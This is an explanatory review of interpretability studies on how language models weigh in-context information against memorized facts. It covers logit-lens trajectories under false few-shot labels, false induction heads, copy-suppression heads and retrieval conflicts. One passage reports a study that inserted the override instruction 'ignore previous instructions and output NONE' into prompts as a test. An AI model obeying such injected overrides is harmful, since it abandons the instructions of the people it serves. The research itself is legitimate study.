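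With false labels, all 11 models did better on most datasets when stopped early. Across 16 tasks, including two toy tasks, GPT-J was more accurate after layer 16 than at the output on 15, and Llama 2 7B was more accurate after layer 19 on all 16. Stopping Pythia-6.9B after layer 5 helped on 11 tasks. Halawi and colleagues take the Llama result as evidence that overthinking is not caused by too little training.

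These counts can make the early layers look better than they are. On a task with two equally common labels, a model that follows the false demonstrations perfectly scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores 50%. An early layer can therefore score higher than the full model without containing any information about the review. This may have happened in Pythia-6.9B, since layer 5 comes well before its critical layer.

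The wording of the prompt also matters. Halawi and colleagues tried 15 formats for SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. With false labels, accuracy rose and then fell across the layers for ten of the formats. Four did not show this pattern, and the remaining one gave poor accuracy even with true labels. The choice of score mattered less. GPT-J also showed overthinking on most datasets when the researchers used ordinary instead of calibrated accuracy, although its early layers then sometimes did no better than chance.

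### How much stopping early recovers

The averages over the 14 datasets give a better idea of the size of the effect. For three models, Halawi and colleagues zeroed out everything the late layers add, which is equivalent to reading the logit lens at the cut-off. They also removed only the late attention heads or only the late MLP blocks. The standard errors are between 1.3 and 1.5 points.

| Calibrated accuracy (%) | GPT-J, cut after layer 16 | GPT-2 XL, cut after layer 30 | GPT-NeoX, cut after layer 32 |
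|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, full model | 37.4 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
| False labels, no late layers | 47.7 | 44.6 | 46.1 |
| False labels, no late attention heads | 47.6 | 46.1 | 44.4 |
| False labels, no late MLP blocks | 38.0 | 42.9 | 44.8 |
| True labels, full model | 65.5 | 54.2 | 61.7 |
| True labels, no late layers | 64.0 | 53.7 | 62.2 |

Stopping GPT-J after layer 16 raises its accuracy on prompts with false labels by 10.3 points. False labels lower the full model's accuracy by 28.1 points, so stopping early recovers a little more than a third of the drop.

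At layer 16, accuracy is 64.0% with true labels and 47.7% with false ones. This 16.3-point difference is already 58% of the final gap. The claim that the early layers hold the correct answer is therefore only partly true. With false labels, they hold it more often than the output does, but less often than they do with true labels.

The last twelve layers of GPT-J raise accuracy by 1.5 points with true labels and lower it by 10.3 points with false ones. On these tasks, someone who didn't know whether the labels in a prompt were reliable would lose little accuracy by stopping at layer 16.

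GPT-J is the most favorable case. The gain for GPT-2 XL is 2.7 points, less than twice the standard error of either accuracy. For GPT-NeoX, the largest model in the study, it is 0.9 points, less than one standard error.

The choice of cut-off may explain part of the GPT-NeoX result. The gap between true and false labels is 16.1 points at layer 32 and 16.5 at the output, so nearly all of it had formed before the cut. When Halawi and colleagues counted tasks, they instead stopped GPT-NeoX after layer 27, and the shortened model beat the full one on 14 of 16. The benefit of stopping early thus depends on choosing the right layer, which differs from model to model.

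### False induction heads

The table also suggests that the late loss in GPT-J comes mainly from attention heads. Removing only the late attention heads recovers almost as much accuracy as removing whole layers, while removing only the MLP blocks recovers almost nothing. This fits the transformer architecture, in which only attention heads can bring information from the demonstrations to the last token. The comparison is uninformative for GPT-NeoX because none of the three removals made a clear difference.

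Halawi and colleagues suspected a variant of the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it. Their variant, which they call a false induction head, would instead find an earlier example of the same class. If the prompt labels every vegetable "sport" and the next item is "beet", the head would attend to the word "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", then raise the probability of "sport". The head may have to sit in a late layer because it depends on the class of each demonstration, which the early layers may not have computed.

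To find such heads, they gave every attention head $h$ a prefix-matching score:

$$PM^{h} = \sum_{i:\,c_i = c} A^{h}_{i} \;-\; \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i:\,c_i \neq c} A^{h}_{i}.$$

Here $A^{h}_{i}$ is the head's attention to the label of demonstration $i$ when the model is about to classify the new item, $c_i$ is the true class of that demonstration, $c$ is the true class of the new item and $m$ is the number of labels. Suppose there are three labels, and a head puts 60% of its attention on the labels that follow vegetables and 10% on the labels that follow items of each other class. Its score for "beet" is 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that puts 30% on the labels that follow items of each class scores 0.3 − 0.6/2 = 0, even though 90% of its attention is on labels.

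In GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, these scores were low in the early layers and increased around the critical layers. To check whether the heads caused the errors, Halawi and colleagues set the outputs of the five highest-scoring GPT-J heads, about 1% of the total, to zero. This reduced the accuracy gap between true and permuted labels by an average of 38.9% over the 14 datasets. Accuracy with true labels fell by 1.3 points. Removing five random heads as a control barely improved accuracy on prompts with false labels and sometimes widened the gap.

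The researchers chose the five heads using only a toy task with objects such as vegetables and sports, so the heads' effect on real datasets is good evidence that they do something general.

Removing the five heads worked less well on other kinds of false prompt, narrowing the gap by an average of 31% with random labels and 15% when half the labels were correct. With half-correct labels, removing the five heads widened the gap by 5% on Ethos, a hate-speech dataset, while removing random heads narrowed it by 7%. On SICK, an inference dataset, removing the five heads widened the gap by 20%, compared with 11% for random heads.

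Some of these percentages are probably unstable because the original gap was small. On the paraphrase dataset MRPC with random labels, removing the five heads closed 116% of the gap, but removing five random heads also closed 47%.

The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends, but not how its output affects the labels' logits. Halawi and colleagues therefore applied the logit lens to each head's output separately. On the toy task, the five heads raised the logit of the permuted label by an average of 6.5 more than that of the correct label. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. This confirms that the five heads favor the false label by far more than chance would explain, although 6.5 is not the amount they add to the model's final logits, because the lens first rescales each head's output to a standard size.

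The five heads account for less than half of the gap, so other components must contribute. On the toy task, removing 15, 35 and 75 heads raised accuracy further. Halawi and colleagues add that zeroing the heads may itself lower accuracy.

### Copying mistakes or learning new labels

The late layers of a model could be using a relabeling learned from the prompt. Someone who read forty reviews in which every good film was labeled "negative" might reasonably conclude that "negative" means good here. If the model is doing the same, its final answer is an error only because the experimenters score it against the original labels.

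Halawi and colleagues tested a simple version of this objection. If the model ignored the meaning of the label words, swapped labels should produce the same trajectories as labels unrelated to sentiment. They replaced "Positive" and "Negative" in SST-2 with "A" and "B" and ran GPT-J again with incorrect demonstrations. Accuracy in the middle layers was above chance with the original words but not with "A" and "B".

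The correct answers in the middle layers therefore depend on what the label words mean. In the terms used for the iPhone prompt, "positive" is the memorized answer for a glowing review. The model has not memorized a link between a glowing review and "A", so the early layers produce no memorized answer.

Halawi and colleagues still observed overthinking when the labels were "A" and "B". They arbitrarily chose "A" as the correct label for a good review. If the demonstrations use "B" for good reviews and the model learns this, its accuracy falls from chance in the middle layers to below chance at the output. The term "overthinking" covers this drop even though the model has correctly learned the task in the prompt.

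The control also doesn't rule out a two-step version of the relabeling account. GPT-J might first determine that a review is positive, then convert "positive" to whatever label positive reviews have in the prompt. With swapped labels, the lens would show "positive" in the middle layers and "negative" at the end. With "A" and "B", the intermediate result would still be "positive", so a score that compares only "A" with "B" would stay at chance until the conversion. Both predictions match what Halawi and colleagues found. A further test would score "positive" and "negative" in the middle layers on the "A" and "B" prompts. If the correct word scores higher there too, it may be a step toward the demonstrated label rather than a competitor to it.

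Research on arithmetic makes the two-step version plausible. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", where the rule is to add one to the ordinary sum. With 16 demonstrations, Gemma-2 9B followed this rule 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six attention heads with those heads' outputs on ordinary addition, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

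Ye and colleagues propose that the early layers compute the ordinary sum and that these heads, several of them in late layers, then add the extra one. If they are right, the "6" that a lens shows in the middle layers is an intermediate result that the model needs to reach "7", rather than a final answer that later layers override.

The same heads also contribute to a task much closer to permuted labels. Ye and colleagues shifted every answer in a set of multiple-choice questions by one letter, so that A became B and B became C. Replacing the six heads' outputs lowered accuracy on the shifted answers and raised it on the original ones. The model still gave some shifted answers, so other components must be able to apply the shift as well.

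Newer models also have heads that resemble false induction heads but work with labels that aren't false. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts that label sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each demonstration sentence into the residual stream at that sentence's label. Later, about ninety heads compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the labels that match.

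Gao and Gao used activation patching to separate the matching from the copying. An attention head uses vectors called keys to determine where it attends and vectors called values to determine what it copies. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, patching the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the effect on the answer. When they replaced the sentence before one label with a sentence of the opposite class, the effect passed mainly through the keys. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class barely changed the answer, so these heads match the sentence's class rather than its wording.

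Halawi and colleagues attribute this same operation to false induction heads. It produces the right answer when the labels are "foo" and "bar" but the wrong one when sentiment labels are swapped. When Gao and Gao tested labels that name the class directly, the same types of head carried the influence of the demonstrations, while the influence of the label's own meaning came from elsewhere in the model. This suggests that permuted and memorized labels reach the output by at least partly different routes.

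The number of heads involved may also help explain why removing five from GPT-J left most of the gap. In Qwen3-4B, no single head directly changes an answer's logit by more than 0.2, and Gao and Gao estimate that a typical answer needs contributions from at least seven heads. GPT-J may rely on fewer heads, however.

GPT-J only partly adopts the permuted labels, scoring an average of 37.4% against the original ones. A model that had fully learned the permuted labels would score close to 0%, and a model that ignored them would score about as well as with true labels.

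Later studies disagree about whether small models can learn flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that they cannot, because the meanings the label words acquired in training are too strong. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models in its label-flipping tests learned the flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding the given text. These included Mamba2-1.3B, which has no attention heads, so copying by attention heads is not the only way to learn a relabeling.

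### True labels, other lenses and newer models

Halawi and colleagues found that stopping at the critical layer also improved accuracy with true labels, on a majority of datasets for every model, so copying false labels can't be the only way the late layers do harm. They suggest that predicting ordinary text, which the models were trained to do, may not match the few-shot task perfectly.

The averages in the table show little of this benefit. With true labels, removing the late layers lowers GPT-J's score by 1.5 points and GPT-2 XL's by 0.5, and raises GPT-NeoX's by 0.5. Both results can be right, because GPT-J's cut-off was later than its critical layer and a few large losses can outweigh many small gains. Overthinking with true labels therefore appears to be common but small.

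Overthinking can also occur without false demonstrations. In a preliminary test on eight tasks, Halawi and colleagues inserted an instruction to ignore previous instructions and output "NONE". GPT-NeoX was more accurate at layer 20 than at its output on these prompts.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the false-label experiments with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M, GPT-Neo 1.3B and GPT-Neo 2.7B. They report that, with false demonstrations, most models and tasks have a layer that is more accurate than the last one. The results they plot are for SICK, where accuracy in these three models peaked at around 40 to 45% in an early layer and then fell to chance. SICK has three labels, so chance is about 33% and the peak is only 7 to 12 points above it.

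Lens bias is less likely to explain these results than those from the logit lens. The tuned lens can show an answer too early, but Halawi and colleagues found the same pattern without it, so this fault is unlikely to explain overthinking in general.

No published study appears to have repeated the layer-by-layer experiment with permuted labels on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The newest model in the original study is Llama 2, from 2023, and the largest has 20 billion parameters. It is therefore unknown whether today's much larger models overthink in this way.

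The closest recent study is *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026). Its false prompts contain eight demonstrations that all have the same label. For example, a description of a dog follows eight examples labeled "cat". Six models with up to 8 billion parameters chose "dog" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51 to 86% with balanced labels. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 86% to 0%.

Liu applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model from 2024. At layers 9 to 11, "dog" scored higher than "cat" on nearly 100% of the test items under both kinds of prompt. By layer 14, accuracy had fallen to 0% with the all-"cat" demonstrations and to 49% with the balanced ones. Liu concludes that the model encodes the correct answer in the middle layers and then overrides it.

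The lens results don't establish this, because Liu scored only descriptions of dogs. If the lens favored "dog" over "cat" at layers 9 to 11 for every animal, it would still be right on every item. The balanced prompts make such a bias more plausible, since their accuracy falls by half even though their labels are correct. Liu argues that comparing the two kinds of prompt rules out lens bias. That is a good argument about where the prompts separate, but a bias they share could still produce the high accuracy in the middle layers. Scoring descriptions of cats at the same layers would show whether it does.

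In patching experiments, which do not depend on a lens, Liu copied attention outputs from a prompt with balanced labels into the matching all-"cat" prompt. In Pythia-1B, doing this at three of the 16 layers raised the average probability of "dog" from 0.05 to 0.43, close to the balanced prompt's 0.44. In Llama-3.2-1B, patching five layers recovered 89% of the difference between the two prompts. These results support the finding that attention to the demonstrations causes the wrong answers.

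Removing heads had a different effect in Pythia-1B than in GPT-J. When Liu zeroed the heads that most strongly promoted "cat", the probability of "dog" stayed near zero. Other components could evidently still produce the wrong answer.

Liu also replaced the single repeated false label with five nonsense words. Across four models, the nonsense words together received 42 to 67% of the probability, and "dog" received less than 0.2%. Liu argues that false induction heads cannot explain this because there is no single misleading label to copy. But a head that copied labels regardless of class could spread probability over all five words. The prefix-matching score would not detect such a head, because it is high only for heads that distinguish between classes.

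## One false statement against one memorized fact

When a few-shot prompt contains false labels, GPT-J's middle layers favor the correct label more often than its output does. The iPhone prompt is a simpler conflict, with one false statement and an in-context answer that the model can copy in a single word. Ortu and colleagues found that the memorized answer ("Apple") and the in-context answer ("Google") gained support together, and then the in-context answer pulled ahead. Under the false-label pattern, "Apple" would instead have led in the middle layers and "Google" would have overtaken it later.

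### Two scores that rise together

Ortu and colleagues took their facts from CounterFact, a dataset that gives each statement a true ending and a plausible false one. They used 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small and another 10,000 for Pythia-6.9B, and applied the logit lens at every token position, not just the last.

In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the memorized answer scored highest at the subject, "iPhone", and the in-context answer scored highest at the word "Google". The first MLP block raised the memorized answer's average logit at the subject from 0.38 to 0.74 in the false sentence, and from 0.90 to 1.93 in the sentence the model has to complete.

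At the last token, both logits rose steadily, from below 1 in the early layers to about 15 at the end. They stayed close together until about the fifth of the 12 layers. After that the in-context answer moved ahead and its lead grew, and it finished with the higher probability on 96% of the prompts. (One sentence of the paper gives the 96% to the factual token, but the rest of its results give that token only 4%.)

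The average logit difference between Google and Apple therefore stays near zero for several layers and then becomes positive. Apple has no early lead, and there is no clear crossover layer. Stopping at an early layer recovered some correct labels in GPT-J, but here it would leave two nearly tied answers with low scores.

The rise in both logits is weaker evidence than the growing gap between them. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so two rising logits do not prove that both answers became more likely. The curves are also averages, which could hide prompts where Apple led for a few layers.

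*Memory vs. Context?* directly tracked the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. It applied the logit lens to capital-city prompts in 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families, with 500 prompts per condition. In every family, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. This fits the joint-rise pattern, although a difference near zero in the early layers could also mean that the logit lens can't detect either answer there.

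Ortu and colleagues also measured how much each component added to Google's lead at the last token. The first five layers added almost nothing. In later layers, the attention blocks nearly always contributed more than the MLP blocks, and most of that contribution came from a few heads. Two heads supplied 75% of the support for the in-context answer in layer 7, and two others supplied 65% of it in layer 9. These heads attend to "Google" and copy it to the last position.

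### A late push against the copied word

The last attention block of GPT-2 small has the opposite effect, reducing the in-context answer's lead by about 0.8. Two heads, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10) and L11H10, account for 70% of everything in the network that favors the memorized answer over the in-context one. Both are in the last two layers, since numbering starts from 0.

Ortu and colleagues found that these heads attend mainly to "Google" and lower its logit, rather than retrieving "Apple" from "iPhone". The reduction is 1.13 in one case and 1.05 in the other, more than for any other heads in the network. These heads' contribution to "Apple" is below the average for their layers. The memorized answer therefore catches up slightly at the end because the logit for "Google" falls, but a graph of the logit difference alone could easily make this look like late recall.

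Two interventions confirm that the heads affect the output. Removing both heads cut the share of memorized answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false word by five raised the share from 4% to about 50%, because these heads subtract what they attend to, and stronger attention makes them subtract more. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to about 50%.

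Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated the GPT-2 experiment and got nearly identical numbers. When they zeroed the two heads' attention to the false word, the memorized answers fell from 412 to 65 in 10,000. When they instead strengthened randomly chosen heads in the same layers by up to ten times, the model still mostly gave the in-context answer.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes what L10H7 and L11H10 do. When the model is already predicting a word that appears earlier in the text, these heads attend to that word and lower its score. The push comes so late because other heads must promote "Google" before these heads can suppress it.

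Copy suppression also explains why Ortu and colleagues needed to remove both heads. Without L10H7, "Google" reaches the last layer with a higher score, so L11H10 suppresses it more. *Copy Suppression* attributes up to half of L10H7's indirect effect to this route through L11H10. An experimenter who removed only L10H7 would therefore underestimate its role. The Pythia models also contain copy-suppression heads, but the effect is weaker.

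### Falsehoods or any copied word

Campregher and colleagues tested whether L10H7 and L11H10 recognize and reject false statements, as the name "factual recall heads" suggests. They put the true answer in the first sentence of the prompt, stating that Apple developed the iPhone and then asking for the developer. If the heads targeted only falsehoods, strengthening them should not have made the model's answers worse.

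The heads suppress a copied word whether or not it is true. When the prompt stated the true answer and the researchers multiplied the heads' attention to it by five, GPT-2 small repeated the answer on less than 90% of prompts. At ten times the normal attention, the rate fell below 70%. Pythia-6.9B's rate also fell below 70% at ten times, and the model mostly produced "the" or "also" instead.

Suppressing "Google" produces "Apple" only if "Apple" is the next most likely word. Campregher and colleagues found that in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts the subject contains the memorized answer, which would make that answer more likely. For example, "Microsoft Office 2007" contains the name of its developer. With the two heads at ten times their normal attention, GPT-2 small gave the memorized answer on 71% of the prompts whose subject contains it. On the others, it gave the memorized answer 23% of the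 time and neither answer 45% of the time.

Much of what looks like recall in GPT-2 small could therefore be copying from the subject's name. Pythia-6.9B is a better test because only 28.6% of its prompts contain the answer in the subject's name. On the remaining prompts, strengthening its three heads still raised the share of memorized answers from about 30% to about 40%.

Another fault in the selection of prompts was that it included many facts GPT-2 did not recall. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, checked whether the memorized answer was each model's first choice when nothing contradicted it. This held for 9,137 of the 10,000 Pythia prompts but only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts.

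Dotsinski and colleagues rebuilt the datasets with a strict filter, which left 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small and 10,697 for Pythia-6.9B. The main results held. The in-context answer won on 95% of the GPT-2 prompts, attention still contributed more than the MLP blocks, and the same few heads stood out.

The finding about the subject position did not generalize. In Pythia-6.9B, the memorized answer was most readable at the words that express the relation, such as "was developed by", rather than at the subject. In GPT-2 small, the subject mattered for cars and electronics but not for arts and entertainment. Product names often begin with the company's name, while an actor's name does not contain their nationality, so Dotsinski and colleagues conclude that the early signal at the subject is probably an artifact of prompts that give away the answer.

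### Changing the sentence

The original prompt repeats a sentence word for word up to the missing answer. A model could complete it by continuing the repetition, without treating "Redefine" as an instruction or comparing two claims about the iPhone. Dotsinski and colleagues so replaced the second sentence with a question, as in "What company developed iPhone? Answer:".

GPT-2 small then gave the memorized answer on 49.8% of 4,329 prompts, compared with 5.0% in the original format. This change in wording had about as large an effect as strengthening the two suppression heads. In Pythia-6.9B, the memorized answer now had the higher average logit, reversing the result for the repeated sentence. Neither experiment changed the model's weights or the facts, so the in-context answer's 96% success rate reflects repetition as much as how strongly the model memorized the facts.

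When Dotsinski and colleagues also strengthened the two heads on the question prompts, the in-context answer fell to 4% of them and the memorized answer rose to 64%. The model gave some other answer on the remaining 32%, so strengthening the heads removes the copied word more reliably than it produces the fact.

Changing the first word of the prompt had a much smaller effect. GPT-2 small gave the memorized answer on 6.4% of prompts that began with "Assess" and 1.9% of those that began with "Review". "Fact Check", which a person would take as a reason to doubt the statement, produced fewer memorized answers (3.4%) than "Redefine".

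Campregher and colleagues also tried three forms of the sentences: the plain form, one beginning "Consider iPhone. It was developed by", and one beginning "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by". They tested every combination of these forms for the false sentence and the sentence to be completed. The table gives the share of 10,000 prompts on which GPT-2 small produced the memorized answer.

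| Form of the false sentence | Completing a plain sentence | Completing a "Consider" sentence | Completing a "Many people know" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.1% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| "Consider" | 21.9% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| "Many people know" | 19.3% | 7.6% | 0.1% |

In each row, the share is lowest where the two sentences have the same form. With two "Many people know" sentences, the model gave the memorized answer ten times in 10,000. This is further evidence that much of the in-context answer's advantage comes from repetition.

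### A newer model with less distinct heads

Dotsinski and colleagues also ran the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model with 32 layers. The model gave the memorized answer on about 15% of the original prompts. Under the logit lens, neither answer's logit changed noticeably in the first 15 layers. Both logits rose slowly until layer 20 and faster after that, and the last layer contributed about half of their final values.

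This pattern may partly be an artifact of the logit lens, and Dotsinski and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with a tuned lens. Until someone does, the flat trajectories in Llama's early layers show only that the logit lens doesn't detect the answers there.

Interventions were less effective in Llama than in the older models. Dotsinski and colleagues switched off the one head that strongly favored the in-context answer and, in a separate run, multiplied by five the attention of two heads that favored the memorized answer. These changes raised the share of memorized answers only from 15% to about 22%. The choice between the two answers may depend on more heads in Llama, or the logit lens may have missed important heads that act mainly through later layers.

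### Memory heads and context heads

The suppression heads in GPT-2 small favor the memorized answer without recalling it. Other researchers have found heads that do seem to recall memorized answers. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired every country with the capitals of other countries to make 62,992 prompts, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Pythia-1.4B gave the memorized capital 43% of the time and the in-context one 26% of the time.

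Yu and colleagues calculated how much each attention head added to the logit difference between the two cities. One "memory head" in the later half of the model consistently shifted this difference toward the memorized capital. When they multiplied its value vectors by −0.7, in-context answers rose to 86.2% and memorized ones fell to 4%.

A negative multiplier makes the head reduce support for the answer it normally favors, rather than just removing its contribution. The result shows that this one head can decide which capital the model gives, but it probably overstates how much the head contributes in an ordinary run. Strengthening the memory head instead had a much smaller effect, raising memorized answers only from 43% to 50%, perhaps because the facts themselves come from the MLP blocks.

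The head's role is also narrow. When Yu and colleagues decoded its weights into words, they found mostly geographical terms. On CounterFact, which covers many subjects, the same intervention reduced both memorized and in-context answers and increased invalid ones. This "memory head" is therefore closer to a head for place names than to one that generally favors what the model learned in training.

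Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, developed the idea into a general account in which memory heads retrieve the memorized answer, context heads retrieve the in-context one, and the conflict arises in the later layers where their outputs meet. Their main evidence comes from GPT-J and from GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads.

Jin and colleagues traced how each answer reached the last token by blocking that token's attention to selected words. In the early and middle layers, the last token first received information about the relation in the question, such as "capital of", and then about the country. The two answers reached it later. When GPT-2 XL gave the memorized capital, blocking attention to the false city made that capital more likely, but blocking attention to the country's name in the false sentence made it less likely.

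The second result is evidence of actual recall. In GPT-2 XL, some of the support for the memorized capital moves from the country's name to the last token, and suppressing the false city could not explain this. Pruning experiments also support dividing the heads into two groups. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the average share of memorized capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the average share of in-context capitals from 50.3% to 88.8%.

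But GPT-2 XL can give the memorized answer without using recall. Jin and colleagues gave it prompts with one sentence stating a country's true capital and another stating a false one. The model chose the true capital 97.6% of the time, and on these prompts it copied the answer to the last token from the true sentence instead of retrieving it from the country's name. Whether a model gives the memorized answer and whether it uses recall therefore need separate tests.

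Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, dispute the claim that a head belongs to one group or the other. They gave a small Gemma model false claims about capitals, either in a single sentence or in a coherent paragraph that supported the claim. They then removed individual heads and measured the change in each answer's probability.

With a single false sentence, removing any one of the four heads with the largest effects raised the probability of the in-context answer by 0.11 to 0.18, so all four supported the memorized answer. With a coherent paragraph and the same weights, two of the four supported the in-context answer instead. Removing them lowered that answer's probability by 0.13 and 0.17 and raised the memorized answer's by 0.07 and 0.09.

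Which answer a head favors can also depend on the subject matter. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia-6.9B that favors the in-context answer when the answer is a place and the memorized answer when it is a language. Its average effect over all prompts is close to zero, so an experimenter who looked only at the average would miss it.

Li and colleagues found that the effects of several heads don't simply add up either. On prompts with a coherent paragraph, the probability of the memorized answer was 0.03 in the unmodified model. Removing the most helpful head raised it to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Changing an early head alters the input to later ones, which may behave differently as a result. This makes it risky to add up head contributions measured one at a time, including the percentages for GPT-2 small.

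### What tips the balance

Yu and colleagues found that a model's choice depends on how common the names are in its training data. The Pythia models' training text is public, so the researchers could count how many documents mention each country and city. The more often a country appeared, the more often the models gave its real capital. The models were also less likely to repeat an in-context city if it was common, so they repeated "Beijing" less often than "Palikir". As models got larger, they gave more memorized answers, first for common countries and then for rarer ones.

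*Memory vs. Context?* repeated these tests on 31 models, with 47,299 prompts about capitals and five other relations, such as a book's author and an athlete's sport. Larger models again tended to give more memorized answers, with a rank correlation of 0.53 over all six relations. The frequency of the country's name had a clear effect in 17 of the 31 models but almost none in Qwen3-32B, the largest, possibly because Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens of training text are enough for it to firmly memorize even rarely mentioned capitals.

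A model sometimes gives few memorized answers because it cannot recall the facts. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors even without a false sentence in the prompt, so their in-context answers on these items do not show how they resolve a conflict between the prompt and a memorized fact.

The wording after the false statement mattered more than size or frequency. Qwen3-14B gave the memorized capital on 0% of prompts when the false statement was followed by "Q: What is the capital of" and the country's name. The rate rose to 95% when the same statement was followed by "Of course, the capital of" instead. Testing only the first wording would have suggested that this model always follows its context.

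Adding text to the prompt can also change which answer a model gives. A coherent passage supporting the false claim made the in-context answer more common in all 31 models. The effect of unrelated text varied by model. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate of in-context answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in the base version of Ministral 3 3B. On average, further training made memorized answers less common in Qwen3 but more common in the Instruct versions of Ministral 3.

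### A fact held back before the competition

In the accounts so far, the model retrieves the memorized fact, but the in-context answer then overrides it at the last token. The false statement could also act earlier by preventing the model from fully retrieving the fact. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) found evidence of this in models that accept both text and images.

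Each prompt contained a false written statement about a celebrity, building or artwork and identified the subject either by name or with a picture. Models were usually more likely to give the memorized answer when the prompt used a picture. In the most extreme case, Gemma-3-12B gave a building's real country on 2% of prompts that named the building and on 83% of prompts that showed it.

To find out why, Paraselli and colleagues stopped the subject's tokens from attending to the false statement. For subjects identified by name, this shifted the model strongly toward the memorized answer. Most of the shift disappeared when they repeated the run but restored the MLP outputs at those tokens from the normal run.

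Together, the two runs suggest that attention to the false statement normally weakens the MLP blocks' retrieval of the fact. Blocking attention made little difference when the model was given a picture instead of a name. Paraselli and colleagues argue that the model takes longer to identify the subject of a picture, so the suppression comes too late to stop the retrieval. They tested only the smaller model from each of three families, on the questions with the largest difference between names and pictures, so the mechanism may be weaker in other models and on other questions.

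Early suppression could produce the same joint rise at the last token. "Apple" might still gain support from layer to layer, but less than it would without the false sentence. Detecting that difference requires a control prompt that omits the false sentence.

In the "Redefine" prompt, any such suppression can affect only the second "iPhone", because the first comes before "Google" and cannot attend to it. The GPT-2 small results show no obvious sign of suppression. After the first MLP block, the memorized answer's logit was higher at the second mention (1.93) than at the first (0.74). But this measurement comes very early in the network, and many of those subjects contain the answer. Measuring the same logit at the second "iPhone" with the false sentence replaced by a neutral one would test for suppression more directly.

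## Answers that lead and lose, and answers that never lead

A model that normally names Apple as the iPhone's developer can come to answer "Google" in two ways. In overriding, "Apple" leads at a middle layer but loses later. In prevention, the false sentence in the prompt keeps "Apple" from ever leading. Halawi and colleagues' results for GPT-J partly fit overriding, because its middle layers gave the true label more often than its output did. Paraselli and colleagues found that attention to a false statement weakened the retrieval of a fact, which is evidence of prevention.

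### Two trajectories with the same ending

The readings below are invented. They illustrate a six-layer model answering a multiple-choice question after the user suggests a wrong option. Each number is the correct option's logit minus that wrong option's logit. The control is the same question without the suggestion.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
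| Overriding | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

Both conflict prompts end with odds of 7.4 to 1 for the user's option. With overriding, the trajectory matches the control up to layer 4, where the odds are 20 to 1 for the correct option, and the user's option overtakes it at layer 6. With prevention, the trajectory diverges from the control at layer 3, just as the correct option would have begun to lead.

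The critical layer is nearly the same in the two cases. The gap from the control reaches half its final size at layer 5 with overriding and at layer 4 with prevention. The cases differ in whether the correct option ever had a clear lead on the conflict prompt.

Averaging the two conflict rows would hide this, since the mean lead at layer 4 is 1, which describes neither row. The control also matters, because an answer the model never memorized would not lead either.

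### Retrieved documents and "parametric suppression"

The clearest recent claim of overriding concerns models that answer questions from a retrieved document. In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) took 500 conflict cases from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia articles. They used the logit lens to rank the gold answer (the one the dataset counts as correct) at every layer.

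In 282 of the 500 cases, the gold answer ranked first at some layer but was not the model's output. It lost its lead in the middle or later layers in 154 cases, and only at the last layer in the other 128. Ma and colleagues call this "parametric suppression". In their account, attention heads bring the answer in from the document, then late MLP blocks overwrite it with what the model memorized.

Halawi and colleagues found the opposite order with false demonstrations. The memorized answer did better in the middle layers, and late attention heads favored the in-context one. Both findings could be true, since the tasks and models differ, but the evidence for the new order has several gaps.

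Ma and colleagues describe their 500 cases first as involving knowledge conflicts and later as error cases, and they do not explain how they identified a conflict. If the model answered all 500 wrongly, the sample leaves out every question on which the gold answer led midway and won. Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the paper, answers about 69% of its Natural Questions test items correctly. At that rate, 500 errors would come from about 1,600 questions, and the 282 flips, where the gold answer led midway and then lost, would be 18% of all questions rather than 56% of the errors.

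The other 218 cases would then be errors in which the gold answer did not rank first at any layer. Some of these could be cases of prevention, but the model may instead have failed to find the answer in the document.

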